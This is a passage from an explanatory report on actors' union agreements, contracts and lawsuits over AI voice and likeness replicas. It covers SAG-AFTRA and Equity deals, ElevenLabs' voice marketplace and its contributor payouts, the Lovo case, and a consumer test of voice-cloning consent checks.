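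| A visual performance reused in another game | A further payment to the performer |

Studios have a reason to prefer independently created replicas for dialogue written in advance because, as the table shows, these replicas have no minimum price. Davis+Gilbert expect more producers to consider them as a way to save money. A studio cannot easily relabel a replica to get the lower price, since using more than a trivial amount of material from work under the contract moves the replica into the first category. The contract does not clearly define "trivial", so the two sides may argue about borderline cases.

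Within 90 days of a game's release, the studio must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performers' pay. The report works best for lines generated before release, which the studio can count, because it can't include what players will prompt a character to say in the following years.

#### Live dialogue during a strike

Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, which stops a studio from using their replicas to make new material. They cannot suspend it for a replica that the studio has already built into a game to generate speech during play.

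Without that exception, a publisher might have to silence a character in a game people had already bought. But the exception also weakens future strikes, because a studio could keep adding new conversations to an online game while the actor who provided the voice was on strike. The 2026 film contract appears to have no such exception.

### The Darth Vader complaint

In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. The voice model was trained on recordings of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice. Carcasole explains in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that before his death, Jones had signed a deal that let Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, use his archived work this way.

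On 19 May SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. It filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US law on collective bargaining. The union said Llama had replaced the work of other actors, who had matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in earlier games, without telling the union or bargaining over terms. It did not object to the permission to clone Jones, and its statement said it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, written by labour lawyers, likewise describes the dispute as mainly about the process rather than the technology.

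The union's argument depends on the idea that Jones and his estate could decide whether anyone copied his voice, but could not give up other members' right to have their union bargain over work those members used to do. An employer could reply that those actors were hired to imitate Jones, so using his own voice with permission creates a different performance and takes nothing they were entitled to.

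The board never decided between these positions. The docket in NLRB's *Llama Productions LLC* (2025) lists no ruling and shows that on 16 July 2025 the board approved the union's request to withdraw the charge. Members had ratified the games contract a week earlier, which suggests that the strike settlement also ended this dispute, although the docket lists no reason for the withdrawal. Whether an estate's permission removes the duty to bargain remains unresolved.

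The new contract only partly addresses this. A studio that obtained a similar replica from a licensor authorised by the performer would not need consent again, but would have to pay at least the minimum for live dialogue. The payment would go to the performer's side, not to the actors who used to imitate the voice. The minimum may not apply if the performer last worked under a union contract more than three years earlier, as many dead performers did.

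In April 2026, Epic extended the technology with Conversations, an experimental feature that lets people who build their own areas within *Fortnite* add AI characters that talk to players. Carcasole reports that the feature uses language models such as Google's Gemini and voices from ElevenLabs. The Vader complaint concerned one character with a famous voice, but a tool like this can fill a game with minor characters whose voices nobody would identify.

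### Replica Studios

Alongside its contracts with employers, SAG-AFTRA made agreements with companies that sell AI voices. These agreements let members license their voices on union terms but don't require them to.

The first of these deals was with Replica Studios, an Australian company founded in 2018 that made voice-overs for games, films and online courses. Actors received a standard union session fee for recording the material for a voice replica, and further pay if they let the company keep using the replica after a set period. The company could instead build a replica from older recordings, for a negotiated price of at least one session fee. It needed an agreement with the estate to replicate a dead performer's voice.

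A game studio using the replica then paid for every 300 lines or 3,000 words of dialogue, according to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*. Monster noises counted as words. The games contract later adopted the same measure of about ten words a line. These prices covered making and licensing replicas, but not training a general voice model.

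Many voice actors reacted angrily to the deal. The union had announced that "affected members" of its voice-over community had approved it, but PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* reported that many experienced game actors felt nobody had consulted them. The union then published the full terms. Each actor could still refuse to make a replica, but that did not answer the objection. Even actors who refused had an interest in the deal, because a cheap licensed voice can take work from them.

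Replica closed on 30 June 2025, nine days before game performers ratified their contract. The company said it had been unable to make a profit in a competitive market, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*. It was looking for a buyer and had announced no long-term plan for its service.

SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* says that, under the union's separate agreement with independent game developers, a company that buys a failed developer's assets also takes on the obligations attached to them and would need the performer's consent for any future use of a replica. The union could bring grievances against a buyer who ignored this, but it would first have to find out that the buyer was using the replica.

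### Narrativ

Narrativ runs an online platform where advertisers hire voice clones for audio advertisements. SAG-AFTRA announced its agreement with the company on 14 August 2024. The performer supplies voice samples, sets a minimum rate no lower than the union's, and can list products they will not promote. An advertiser must identify the product and send the script before using the clone. The performer can then accept, refuse or ask for more money. An agent can handle all of this for them, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

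This is much closer to hiring an actor for a job than to buying a voice. The performer knows what the clone will say and for whom, and consent for one brand does not extend to another. SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) also requires Narrativ to stop new uses of a clone during a strike under that contract. If the performer leaves, Narrativ must delete the clone and the recordings used to make it. Narrativ may not use either to train a foundational model, a general voice model on which a company can build clones of particular people.

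Many advertisers have not signed the union's contract, which would normally leave the performer without its protection. In these cases, Narrativ signs for the individual production and becomes the employer, so the actor can pursue Narrativ for unpaid fees.

A committee of actors who regularly work in commercials approved the deal, followed by the union's National Executive Committee. Members did not vote on it. In SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*, Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that some members would not be interested, but told the rest that they now had a "safe option". The deal does not appear to have caused a public backlash like the one over Replica.

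The addendum expired on 31 March 2025, and neither side appears to have announced a renewal. Similar terms reached the wider industry through the commercials contract that the union's board sent to members for ratification in April 2025. That contract requires consent before anyone creates a replica or uses performers' data for training. The fee for a generated performance is 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual payments for holding and using an advertisement. An advertiser therefore pays more in session fees for a replica than for the actor, and has to save money elsewhere to gain from using one.

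### Ethovox

The Ethovox agreement, announced on 28 October 2024, is the only one of the three designed for training. Cissy Jones, a video game voice actor, founded Ethovox to build a foundational voice model using only recordings from speakers who had agreed. No speaker should be recognisable in the model's output, so performers consent to, and get paid for, a use that recognition-based rights hardly cover.

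SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) sets a minimum fee of $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour. Performers also share at least 3.6% of the model's gross revenue, in proportion to the hours of each performer's audio in the model.

An actor who records for four hours receives a minimum fee of $563 + 6 × $148 = $1,451. If the model contains 1,000 hours of speech and earns $1 million in a year, the performers share $36,000, or $36 per hour of speech, and this actor receives $144. Revenue would have to reach about $10 million for the actor's share to match the original fee. Each additional hour of other people's speech reduces the actor's share unless it brings in more revenue.

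The session fees make a large model very expensive. At $296 an hour, recording the 6.1 million hours of speech used to train ZONOS3-Mini would cost about $1.8 billion. Ethovox could use far less speech or use old recordings. For old recordings, it needs written consent and must pay at least one hour's fee, however long they are. An audiobook narrator could contribute 100 hours for as little as $563, though all 100 would count towards the narrator's share of revenue.

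Consent lasts as long as Ethovox uses the model. Unlike at Narrativ, a performer cannot leave and have their contribution deleted. A clone of one person's voice is easy to delete, but a general model's parameters reflect all of its training data, so reliably removing one speaker would usually require retraining the model.

If the company sells the model, the union has more power than any individual performer. All consents lapse until the buyer agrees to the same obligations and the union accepts the buyer. The union may refuse a buyer for any reason, unlike under the film contract.

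SAG-AFTRA can also check the payments. Ethovox must give the union a list of performers and their shares within 60 days of adding their recordings, report its revenue every quarter and open its accounts for an audit. Payments more than 30 days late incur a 5% penalty, which can grow to the full amount owed. Arbitration is available only for disputes involving $250,000 or less, so the union would have to take a larger claim to court.

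Committees again approved the deal without a membership vote. Jones said that Ethovox had consulted voice actors throughout, which may have spared it the reaction Replica faced. The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. There appears to be no public announcement of an extension or a finished model. Expiry would end Ethovox's right to add recordings under these terms. Performers whose recordings are already in the model would have a good argument that their revenue share continues, because the agreement grants it for as long as Ethovox uses the model and preserves obligations meant to outlast the term.

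### Did union approval make licensed cloning work?

As written, the Narrativ and Ethovox contracts support Crabtree-Ireland's description of a "safe option". Performers know what they are agreeing to and have a minimum price, and the union can enforce both. For licensed cloning to work as a business, performers also have to earn worthwhile sums and the companies have to survive.

Neither the union nor the companies appear to have published how many performers joined any of the three deals or what they earned. The union should have both figures for Ethovox, because the company has to report them. SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on Ethovox describes these reports but gives no totals. The closest public figure is for an earlier arrangement covering advertisements that change with a listener's circumstances, such as the local weather. SAG-AFTRA credits that arrangement with "hundreds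 of jobs" since 2019 but does not give the pay, and those jobs are weak evidence of demand for clones.

Replica is the only one of the three companies with a clear commercial result, and it failed. Its closure shows that union approval could not bring in enough paying customers. A developer who needed a cheap voice could go to ElevenLabs or another large competitor that had not accepted the same terms. The closure does not prove that the union's terms were too expensive, since young companies in a crowded market often fail.

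The games and commercials contracts may promote licensed cloning more than a union endorsement does, because they bind the companies that buy voices. A studio under the games contract needs a performer's permission to use a recognisable clone, and a platform that already has that permission can spare the studio from having to ask for it. Developers outside the contract have no such reason to choose a licensed voice, and even a studio under it can avoid the platform's fees by using a voice that nobody recognises.

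## British actors and the Equity–Pact agreement

To scan an actor, a film crew photographs them from many angles at once, and software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional model of the body. In autumn 2025, The Guardian reported that British actors feared producers or AI companies would use these scans to train AI models that would eventually take their work. The actor Olivia Williams suggested copying the "nudity rider", the part of a contract that sets conditions for a nude scene. Under her proposal, a production could use the scan only for the scene it was made for, and would have to delete every copy after editing.

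An actor who wanted such terms had to get them by contract, because the law offered little help. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) says a government report acknowledged that the United Kingdom has no general right to one's own image. Most film and television contracts follow minimum terms that the performers' union Equity negotiates with the producers' trade body, the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television (Pact). In 2025 those minimum terms did not mention AI.

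### The data access campaign

British law gives people the right to ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to answer and usually cannot charge a fee. In autumn 2025 Equity announced that it would help members send these requests in large numbers to technology and entertainment companies. The requests were meant to reveal whether a company had used a member's image or voice in AI products without consent. They were also a bargaining tactic, since a company facing thousands of requests might prefer to negotiate with the union.

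The requests were better suited to finding scans than training data. A producer that has scanned an actor probably keeps the file under the actor's name and can find it. A developer that has copied millions of hours of video may have no record of who appears in it, and could reply that it cannot identify the person asking. Even a full answer would only give the actor information. To stop the use, the actor would have to rely on another right or go to court.

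Equity does not appear to have published how many members sent requests or how the companies replied. It has since credited a ballot on scanning, rather than the data requests, with changing the producers' position. The campaign may have added some pressure, but there is no public evidence that it uncovered misuse or produced an agreement.

### The ballot on refusing scans

In an indicative ballot that closed on 18 December 2025, Equity asked members whether they would be prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. It balloted all 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers in the union who had worked under a Pact agreement since the last negotiation in 2021. Turnout was 75.1%, or about 5,800 people, and 99.6% of them voted yes, according to InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers*.

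Turnout was far higher than in either vote on the Hollywood contracts, partly because Equity balloted only people who had recently worked under the agreements. The American union balloted a much larger membership, many of whom rarely get film work.

The vote was "indicative", meaning it measured opinion but did not authorise industrial action. British law protects a union that organises such action only if it has first held a statutory ballot, which at the time had to be a postal vote with a turnout of at least half. Equity said it would hold a statutory ballot if Pact refused to put the protections into the agreements. The indicative result suggested that the union would easily meet the turnout requirement.

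Refusing a scan is action short of a strike. It asks much less of members than a strike does, because an actor who refuses can still perform and expect to be paid. The production loses only the scan, but that could still be disruptive on a film that depends on visual effects. Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, said that 90% of British film and television used these agreements and that more than three quarters of the artists working under them belonged to the union.

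### The producers' position

Pact replied to the campaign that most productions do not scan their casts. If that is right, a boycott of scanning would not have affected most producers, and the threat mattered mainly to the makers of expensive films and series. But a rule requiring consent for scans would then also place very little burden on most producers.

The claim also leaves out replicas that need no scan. Even a modest television drama may give the producer enough footage and recorded speech to build a replica of an actor who was never scanned.

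The two sides had been talking for 18 months when the ballot closed. Fleming called the result a stalemate and said that Equity wanted protections that would "build on, not merely replicate" those the American union won in 2023. His wording suggests that the producers had offered something close to the 2023 terms. Producers had a commercial interest in remaining free to use replicas. The government report found that authorised replicas can lower producers' costs and earn money for performers, but that unauthorised ones can take work and income from them.

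Morning Star reported that after the ballot, Pact met Equity's deadline for an improved offer, which included new wording on AI. Fleming credited the members' "determination to secure AI protections". The timing supports that account, although talks were due to resume in January whatever the ballot's result.

Equity did not accept the improved offer. In April 2026 its delegation to Los Angeles sat in on some of the American union's negotiations and met producers who also work under the Pact agreement. When American actors ratified their contract in June, Equity said its members would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026).

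In December, Equity had wanted to improve on the American terms of 2023. It now treated the newer, stronger American terms as its minimum. This helped the union with the large American streaming companies, which film in both countries. It would have been hard for them to argue that rules they had just accepted in Hollywood were unworkable in Britain. Smaller British producers had not accepted those rules.

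### The November 2026 offer

Equity put a three-year offer to almost 8,000 members in an online ballot that opened on 16 November 2026. The union's public summary confirms that the offer protects digital likenesses but does not set out the detailed terms, according to EconoTimes, which takes them from a report in the Guardian:

- A producer must get the performer's permission for each project in which it uses a replica.
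- The performer receives payment when a producer uses the replica.
- The producer must limit access to people with a legitimate business need.
- The producer may not use a replica during a strike if that use requires the performer's consent.

The permission rule is meant to end "blanket consent", in which an actor agrees once to any future use (Cedar News, *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'*, 2026). For example, if an actor agrees to a replica for one series of a detective drama, the producer has to ask again before using it in a spin-off film, and the actor will know what the film is before deciding. This meets part of Williams's proposal. None of the reported terms requires a producer to delete the scan when the project ends.

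The public accounts give no rate for the payments, so it is impossible to tell whether a replica will cost a producer much less than bringing the actor back or the same amount, as it generally does under the Hollywood contract.

The strike rule resembles the American one, but it may work differently because British law bars unions from striking in support of workers at other employers. During the 2023 Hollywood strike, Equity members working under British contracts had to keep filming American productions. It is unclear from the reported wording whether an American strike would also stop the use of British actors' replicas. If the rule covers only Equity's own strikes, a studio could keep using those replicas in London while its American cast refused to work.

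Equity had also asked for other parts of the American contract. *AI and the Creative Industries*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, lists explicit protection against replicas made without a scan, and consent before a replica is used to dub a performance into another language. Press reports of the British offer mention neither, though both may be in the full agreement. Protection against replicas made without a scan would matter a great deal if Pact is right that most productions do not scan actors.

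Creamer (2026) reports in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that the deal includes safeguards that "prioritise human creativity in the industry". This sounds like the American statement of preference for human performers. A test for synthetics backs the American statement, but no British equivalent of that test appears in the published descriptions of the deal.

#### Training

Equity told members that the offer contains no explicit protection against the use of their performances to train AI systems. The union had asked for a rule requiring informed consent.

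This omission leaves the actors' original worry about scans largely unaddressed. The limits on access should make it harder for a scan to leave the production company, and an actor could argue that training is a use that needs permission. A producer could reply that permission is required for replicas, and that a general video model is not a replica of anybody. The agreement does not appear to settle this dispute. Data protection law and performers' rights may still restrict some training, but each actor would have to enforce these protections individually.

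The American union did not win a consent rule for training either, but its contract at least entitles it to notice of certain licences. That makes it hard to accept, on training, Fleming's description of the British terms as "the best AI provisions in the business".

#### The vote

Equity recommended that members accept the terms in a ballot that closed at noon on 30 November 2026. As of 5 December, it does not appear to have announced the result, so the terms may not take effect. If members voted to accept them, the agreement will run from January 2027 to 31 December 2029.

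Members were voting on the whole package. Minimum fees would rise by 24.1% over three years for films with budgets above £50 million, including 17% in the first year, and by 13.5% for films between £30 million and £50 million. Television minimums would rise by 9%, and the agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so further payments would come sooner. The offer also requires at least 72 hours' notice for self-taped auditions and adds rules on bullying, hair and make-up, and casting disabled artists in disabled roles. Because members could not reject the gap on training without rejecting everything else, a large majority in favour would reveal little about what actors think of the AI terms.

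The British agreement would expire six months before the American one, so Equity would probably begin its next negotiation without a new Hollywood contract to use as a benchmark.

On the day the ballot closed, Equity published an open letter asking the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, to establish "personality rights" in law. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox and Judi Dench signed it, and Equity said more than 5,000 members had too, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). The letter says that replicas "can be generated by anyone and made to do anything". An agreement with Pact binds the producers who use it, but not other people who make replicas. The letter also asks for rights for politicians and the general public, for whom a performers' union cannot negotiate.

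### The Welsh television agreement

Equity had already obtained AI terms in a smaller part of the industry, through an agreement with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru (TAC), which represents independent television producers in Wales. The agreement covers programmes commissioned by S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Equity members approved it on 8 June 2026. Every vote was in favour, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*, which does not give the number of voters. The agreement lasts until 31 December 2027 and raises minimum fees by 7.5%, backdated to July 2025.

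The agreement's AI terms prohibit anyone from digitally recreating, reusing or exploiting a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent and "appropriate contractual safeguards". This wording covers more than replicas, and could include training a model on a recorded performance even if the model never produces a recognisable copy. Simon Curtis of Equity Wales said that performers could not accept having their work "scraped, replicated and monetised" without consent, which suggests that the union had training in mind. A producer might answer that the clause would have mentioned training if it were meant to cover it.

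The S4C agreement shows that British producers would sign a broad consent rule, at least in a small sector that makes programmes for one public broadcaster. It is weaker evidence of what Pact could have accepted, because Pact's negotiations also involved international streaming companies, which have large film libraries and more to gain from AI licences.

### Child voice actors and the "take it or leave it" clause

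Two weeks after the Welsh vote, the Agents of Young Performers Association published its *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026). The letter says that a major studio offered child voice actors contracts for a long-running animated series and insisted that they agree to the use of AI. The AI clause would let the studio use a child's voice in all commercial assets of the franchise. When the children's representatives objected, the letter says, the studio's attitude was "take it or leave it". *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people signed the letter.

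The letter does not name the series. The A.V. Club's *Peppa Pig in hot ham water for requiring child voice actors* notes that Deadline identified it as *Peppa Pig*, which belongs to the toy company Hasbro. Hasbro answered that it was committed to protecting child actors and wanted to discuss AI transparently and responsibly, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Polémica en 'Peppa Pig'* (2026). The contract is not public, so the account of its terms comes from the people who opposed it.

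Voice clones are particularly valuable in children's animation because they do not age. Producers of a long-running cartoon normally have to recast a child's part as the actor grows up, but a clone made from one session with a six-year-old could voice the character for decades, including in toys and advertisements. The child cannot legally consent to this and may feel differently about it as an adult. The agents argue that a voice should not become a "permanent commercial asset" before its owner is old enough to decide.

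Like any actor negotiating alone, the families could either sign or give up the part, which the studio could then offer to another child. The existing Pact agreement had no AI terms for an agent to invoke. If studios had been required to seek consent separately for each project, they could not have obtained an indefinite licence across a franchise. A studio could still have refused to hire a child whose parents would not agree to a replica for the series itself.

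Adults receive similar offers. Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (October 2026) warned members about a job in which the performer would assign all rights in their voice, likeness and performance to the game's publisher. For a single fee, the publisher could train AI models on the recordings, build a voice model and use it anywhere, forever, including in a sequel. The guidance explained the risks to members and their agents but did not bind the publisher, and an actor who needed the work could still accept.

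## ElevenLabs and the market in licensed voices

ElevenLabs has the paying customers that Replica Studios could not find. *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) put its reported revenue at $600 million in July 2026. Among other products, the company sells access to the Voice Library, a catalogue of voice clones that customers use for audiobooks, advertisements, videos and telephone agents. Many of the clones come from ordinary users, whom ElevenLabs pays when a paying customer generates speech with their voice. No union negotiated the terms, so contributors must accept the company's standard contract to take part.

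### One voice in the library

ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum*, last updated in March 2026, allows people to share only their own voices, unaltered, and bars Illinois residents from taking part. ElevenLabs does not explain this exclusion, but Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, including voiceprints, that lets people sue companies directly.

A narrator who wants to offer her voice through ElevenLabs takes out a paid subscription and makes a professional clone, the kind that requires fine-tuning. ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?* recommends about two hours of clean recordings. She must then read a short text aloud within a time limit, a "Voice Captcha" that *Introducing Voice Actor Payouts* describes as a check that her voice matches the uploaded samples. This should stop someone who has uploaded another narrator's audiobook, although a person with a second cloning program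 might generate the text in the stolen voice before time runs out. Training usually takes a few hours. Staff then review the voice for slurs and references to celebrities, among other things, before customers can find it.

The narrator also has some say over what customers do with her voice. According to ElevenLabs (2026), contributors decide which use cases to allow. The addendum names only one such control, "live moderation", which checks customers' text for prohibited categories. ElevenLabs does not guarantee that this moderation will catch everything. If the narrator turns it on later, it applies only to customers who add her voice after that. Unlike at Narrativ, she does not see the scripts or approve the customers.

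Her main decision affecting price is the notice period, the time her voice stays available after she withdraws it. She can choose anything from immediate removal to two years, and a longer period may earn a higher rate. She can lengthen the period later but not shorten it. ElevenLabs calculates the rate from "factors that we determine", including the customer's subscription and the number of characters generated. It shows her an estimate of her earnings but does not promise them. She earns nothing when customers on free plans use her voice.

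Morrison, in *How to monetize your voice with ElevenLabs Voice Library*, gives a default rate of about $0.03 per 1,000 characters. A 70,000-word novel has roughly 420,000 characters, counting spaces, so the narrator would earn about $12.60 (420 × $0.03) from the audiobook. ElevenLabs advertises that independent authors can produce a full-length audiobook with library voices for less than $100 in credits. One of its contributors, the audiobook producer Simon Patrick, recalls that conventional production cost more than $3,000 a title.

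ElevenLabs caps the rate at $0.01 a minute for ElevenAgents, its product for automated conversations, so a thousand hours of customer service calls in the narrator's voice would earn her at most $600. The company pays her about once a week through Stripe, a payment company, after her earnings reach a minimum, which is $10 in most countries. She must keep a paid subscription to receive the payments.

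Suppose she chose a two-year notice period and withdraws her voice on 1 January 2027. New customers can no longer add it, but anyone who already had it in their account can keep generating speech until the end of 2028. They can keep using that speech afterwards, so an author could publish a new audiobook in her voice long after she had left the library, provided the author generated the audio before the notice period ended.

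### What ElevenLabs may do with the recordings

Withdrawing a voice ends its public listing, but ElevenLabs has a separate licence to the recordings. For most contributors outside Europe, its *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* lets the company use their recordings and voices to provide and improve its services and "to develop new services and products". The licence is perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free, and ElevenLabs can pass it on to other companies. The company promises not to "commercialize your voice on a standalone basis" without permission. That promise covers selling a clone of the narrator's voice, but not selling a general speech model trained on recordings of her and thousands of other people.

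ElevenLabs can use the narrator's recordings to improve its models unless she opts out in her account settings. Opting out does not affect earlier uses or anything that resulted from them. If she uploads two hours of audio and opts out a month later, a model may already have learned from it, and removing one speaker from a trained model is difficult. She receives no separate payment for training. Narrativ's union agreement prohibits this use, while Ethovox's provides a share of revenue for it.

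Contributors in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get better terms. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* limits the licence to the duration set out in the terms and the addendum, and makes it subject to applicable law. In most of these countries, the company needs a valid reason to change the terms and must give 30 days' notice of a change with material legal effect. In Germany, the notice period is at least six weeks. Outside these countries, ElevenLabs can normally make a change effective immediately, and contributors accept it by continuing to use the service. ElevenLabs can evidently run the same library on terms more favourable to contributors, since it already does so where consumer and data protection law is stronger. Training is opt-out in both versions.

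### What a voice earns

Payouts to voice contributors have grown quickly. ElevenLabs started them in February 2024, and later that year its *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts* announced that contributors had earned a total of $1 million. The total reached $11 million in November 2025 and was more than $22 million about six months later, when over 10,400 people were earning. By November 2026, the company's home page, *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform*, advertised more than 17,500 voices.

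Dividing $22 million by 17,500 gives about $1,257 per voice since the payouts began. This is rough, because the two numbers come from different months and the catalogue includes voices that ElevenLabs supplied itself. Some people list several voices, such as Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, who has 20. The average contributor had earned about $2,115 in total. The $11 million paid in the latest six months averages about $1,058 per contributor, or $176 a month.

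For comparison, two hours of recording under SAG-AFTRA's Ethovox agreement pays a minimum of $563 + 2 × $148 = $859. The average contributor to the library would earn that in about five months and then keep earning, so the library does not look like a bad deal on average. But the union fee is guaranteed, whereas the library's payments depend on customers choosing the voice. At $0.03 per 1,000 characters, customers would need to generate about 68 novels in the narrator's voice for the narrator to earn $859.

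Earnings are also unequal, which the average does not show. Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month* reported on the most successful contributors when the total was just over $5 million. If only 100 people had earned $10,000 a month over the latest six months, they would have received $6 million of the $11 million, leaving the other 10,300 with an average of about $81 a month. ElevenLabs has not published the median, which would show what a typical contributor earns. Its count of 10,400 also excludes people who uploaded a voice and earned nothing.

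The people featured in the company's publicity are among its highest earners. Patrick makes a full-time living from his voice, which is listed as "Christopher". Jessica Anne Bogart, who has acted in animated series for two decades, earned more from the library than from her previous five years of acting. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a similar case without naming the AI company. Victoria Lynn Carroll, a voice-over artist, spent about a day on each of two clones and now earns over $4,500 a month from them. She says the income has made up for a fall in her ordinary work over the last few years, which she attributes to AI.

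If ElevenLabs' reported revenue of $600 million is a yearly figure, its payouts to contributors, at the rate of the latest six months, were about 3.7% of revenue. That is almost the same as the 3.6% minimum in the Ethovox agreement. The comparison makes the union deal look slightly better than it is, because ElevenLabs also earns money from products that use no library voice, so contributors' share of the revenue from library voices alone must be higher. However, Ethovox owes its percentage under a contract that lets the union inspect its accounts. ElevenLabs has not committed to any percentage, and the addendum gives contributors no right to an audit.

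### The marketplace for famous voices

ElevenLabs handles celebrity voices separately, through its Iconic Marketplace. It opened with the voices of Michael Caine and more than 25 others, including Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel, Maya Angelou and Alan Turing. Agencies such as CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights of dead celebrities, represent some of these celebrities. Only verified performers and rights holders can offer a voice, according to The Decoder.

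A company that wants to use Caine's voice must submit a request describing the project, its audience and how it will use the voice. ElevenLabs passes the request to the rights holder, who then agrees terms with the company. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* compares the process to a talent agency, because nobody may generate audio for a commercial project until the rights holder has approved it and signed.

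| | Voice Library | Iconic Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Who can offer a voice | Adults outside Illinois who pass the checks | Verified performers, estates and other rights holders |
| Who approves a use | Nobody, if it is within the contributor's settings | The rights holder, for each commercial project |
| Who sets the price | ElevenLabs, by formula | The rights holder and the customer |

ElevenLabs therefore lets famous people approve each use of their voice, while everyone else gives general permission. This is partly because of the cost of review. A rights holder can afford to have an agent read a proposal for a major advertising campaign, but nobody would pay an agent to consider a request worth $12.60. Narrativ's agreement shows that ordinary actors can approve scripts one at a time when the union sets a minimum price high enough to justify the effort. ElevenLabs could offer its library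 contributors something in between, such as a list of the projects that used their voice, but the addendum does not require it to.

### Lawsuits over voices used without permission

ElevenLabs pays people who agreed to join its library, but it has also been accused of using voices without permission. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, together with an author and a publisher, sued the company in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that it had used their audiobooks to make two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam". Their case relied on the narrators' rights in their own voices and on the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing copy protection, which audiobook sellers use on their files. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the voices were clones of the narrators.

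The actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage got further in their lawsuit against Lovo. In July 2025, Judge Oetken decided which of their claims could go forward.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Messages on Fiverr set limits on the use of the recordings |
| New York's law on commercial use of a voice | Survived | Colleagues recognised the clones, whatever names Lovo gave them |
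| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo allegedly sold customers rights that it did not have |
| Copyright, use of Sage's real recording | Survived | Lovo played it to investors |
| Copyright, training | Dismissed, but the actors could refile | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, speech produced by the clones | Dismissed | Imitating a recording does not copy it |
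| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices did not identify the source of a product |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim mostly repeated the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's law on use of a voice replaces them |

The consumer protection claim matters to anyone who buys a cloned voice. Lovo told subscribers that they would get full commercial rights to whatever they made. Oetken reasoned that if the voices were unlicensed, subscribers could be liable under New York law and had bought something worth less than Lovo promised. This gives businesses a reason to pay for a voice whose owner has agreed, as the library's contributors have. The reason is probably weaker for hobbyists, who are unlikely to be sued.

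The main claim could have failed because New York allows only one year to sue over the commercial use of a voice, and Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. For a photograph, the year normally runs from first publication. Oetken accepted that a clone may be different because it keeps producing new speech, and each new clip might count as a new publication. If other judges agree, a person who discovers an old clone can still sue as long as someone is using it.

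Fiverr's standard terms let the buyer of a basic voice-over use it "forever and for any purpose", apart from commercials and broadcasting. In response to the contract claim, Lovo argued that this included training. Oetken let the actors argue otherwise because each had obtained a promise of narrower use in separate messages. A contributor to the ElevenLabs library normally has no such messages and depends entirely on the standard terms.

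The actors refiled their training claim, and in September 2025 Lovo asked the court to dismiss it again, calling it "conclusory, speculative" (MLex, *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors*, 2025). Lovo argued that the kinds of model described in the new complaint do not copy the actual sounds of a recording. Before Oetken ruled on the motion, the case was stopped by Lovo's Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells its assets to pay its debts. Lovo estimated its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law, which cannot include much for the actors. The case still appears to be on hold, so the surviving claims may never reach trial.

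Larger companies face similar complaints about training. In the summer of 2026, Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Unlike Lovo, both companies could afford damages if they lost.

### Consumer Reports' test of consent checks

A market in licensed voices depends partly on how hard it is to get the same voice without a licence. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio and noted what each company did to confirm that the speaker had consented.

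Only Descript and Resemble AI had meaningful checks. Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a statement of consent, and Resemble AI asked for speech recorded live, though the researchers could get around these checks. The other four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical check and only asked users to tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice.

This is consistent with ElevenLabs' account of the Voice Captcha, which protects professional clones and the library. The company also sold instant clones, which need only a short clip. A customer who wanted a particular narrator's voice could therefore pay to use her listed clone or, by falsely ticking the consent box, make an instant clone from her published work and pay her nothing. The instant clone would be less faithful but might be good enough for a short video.

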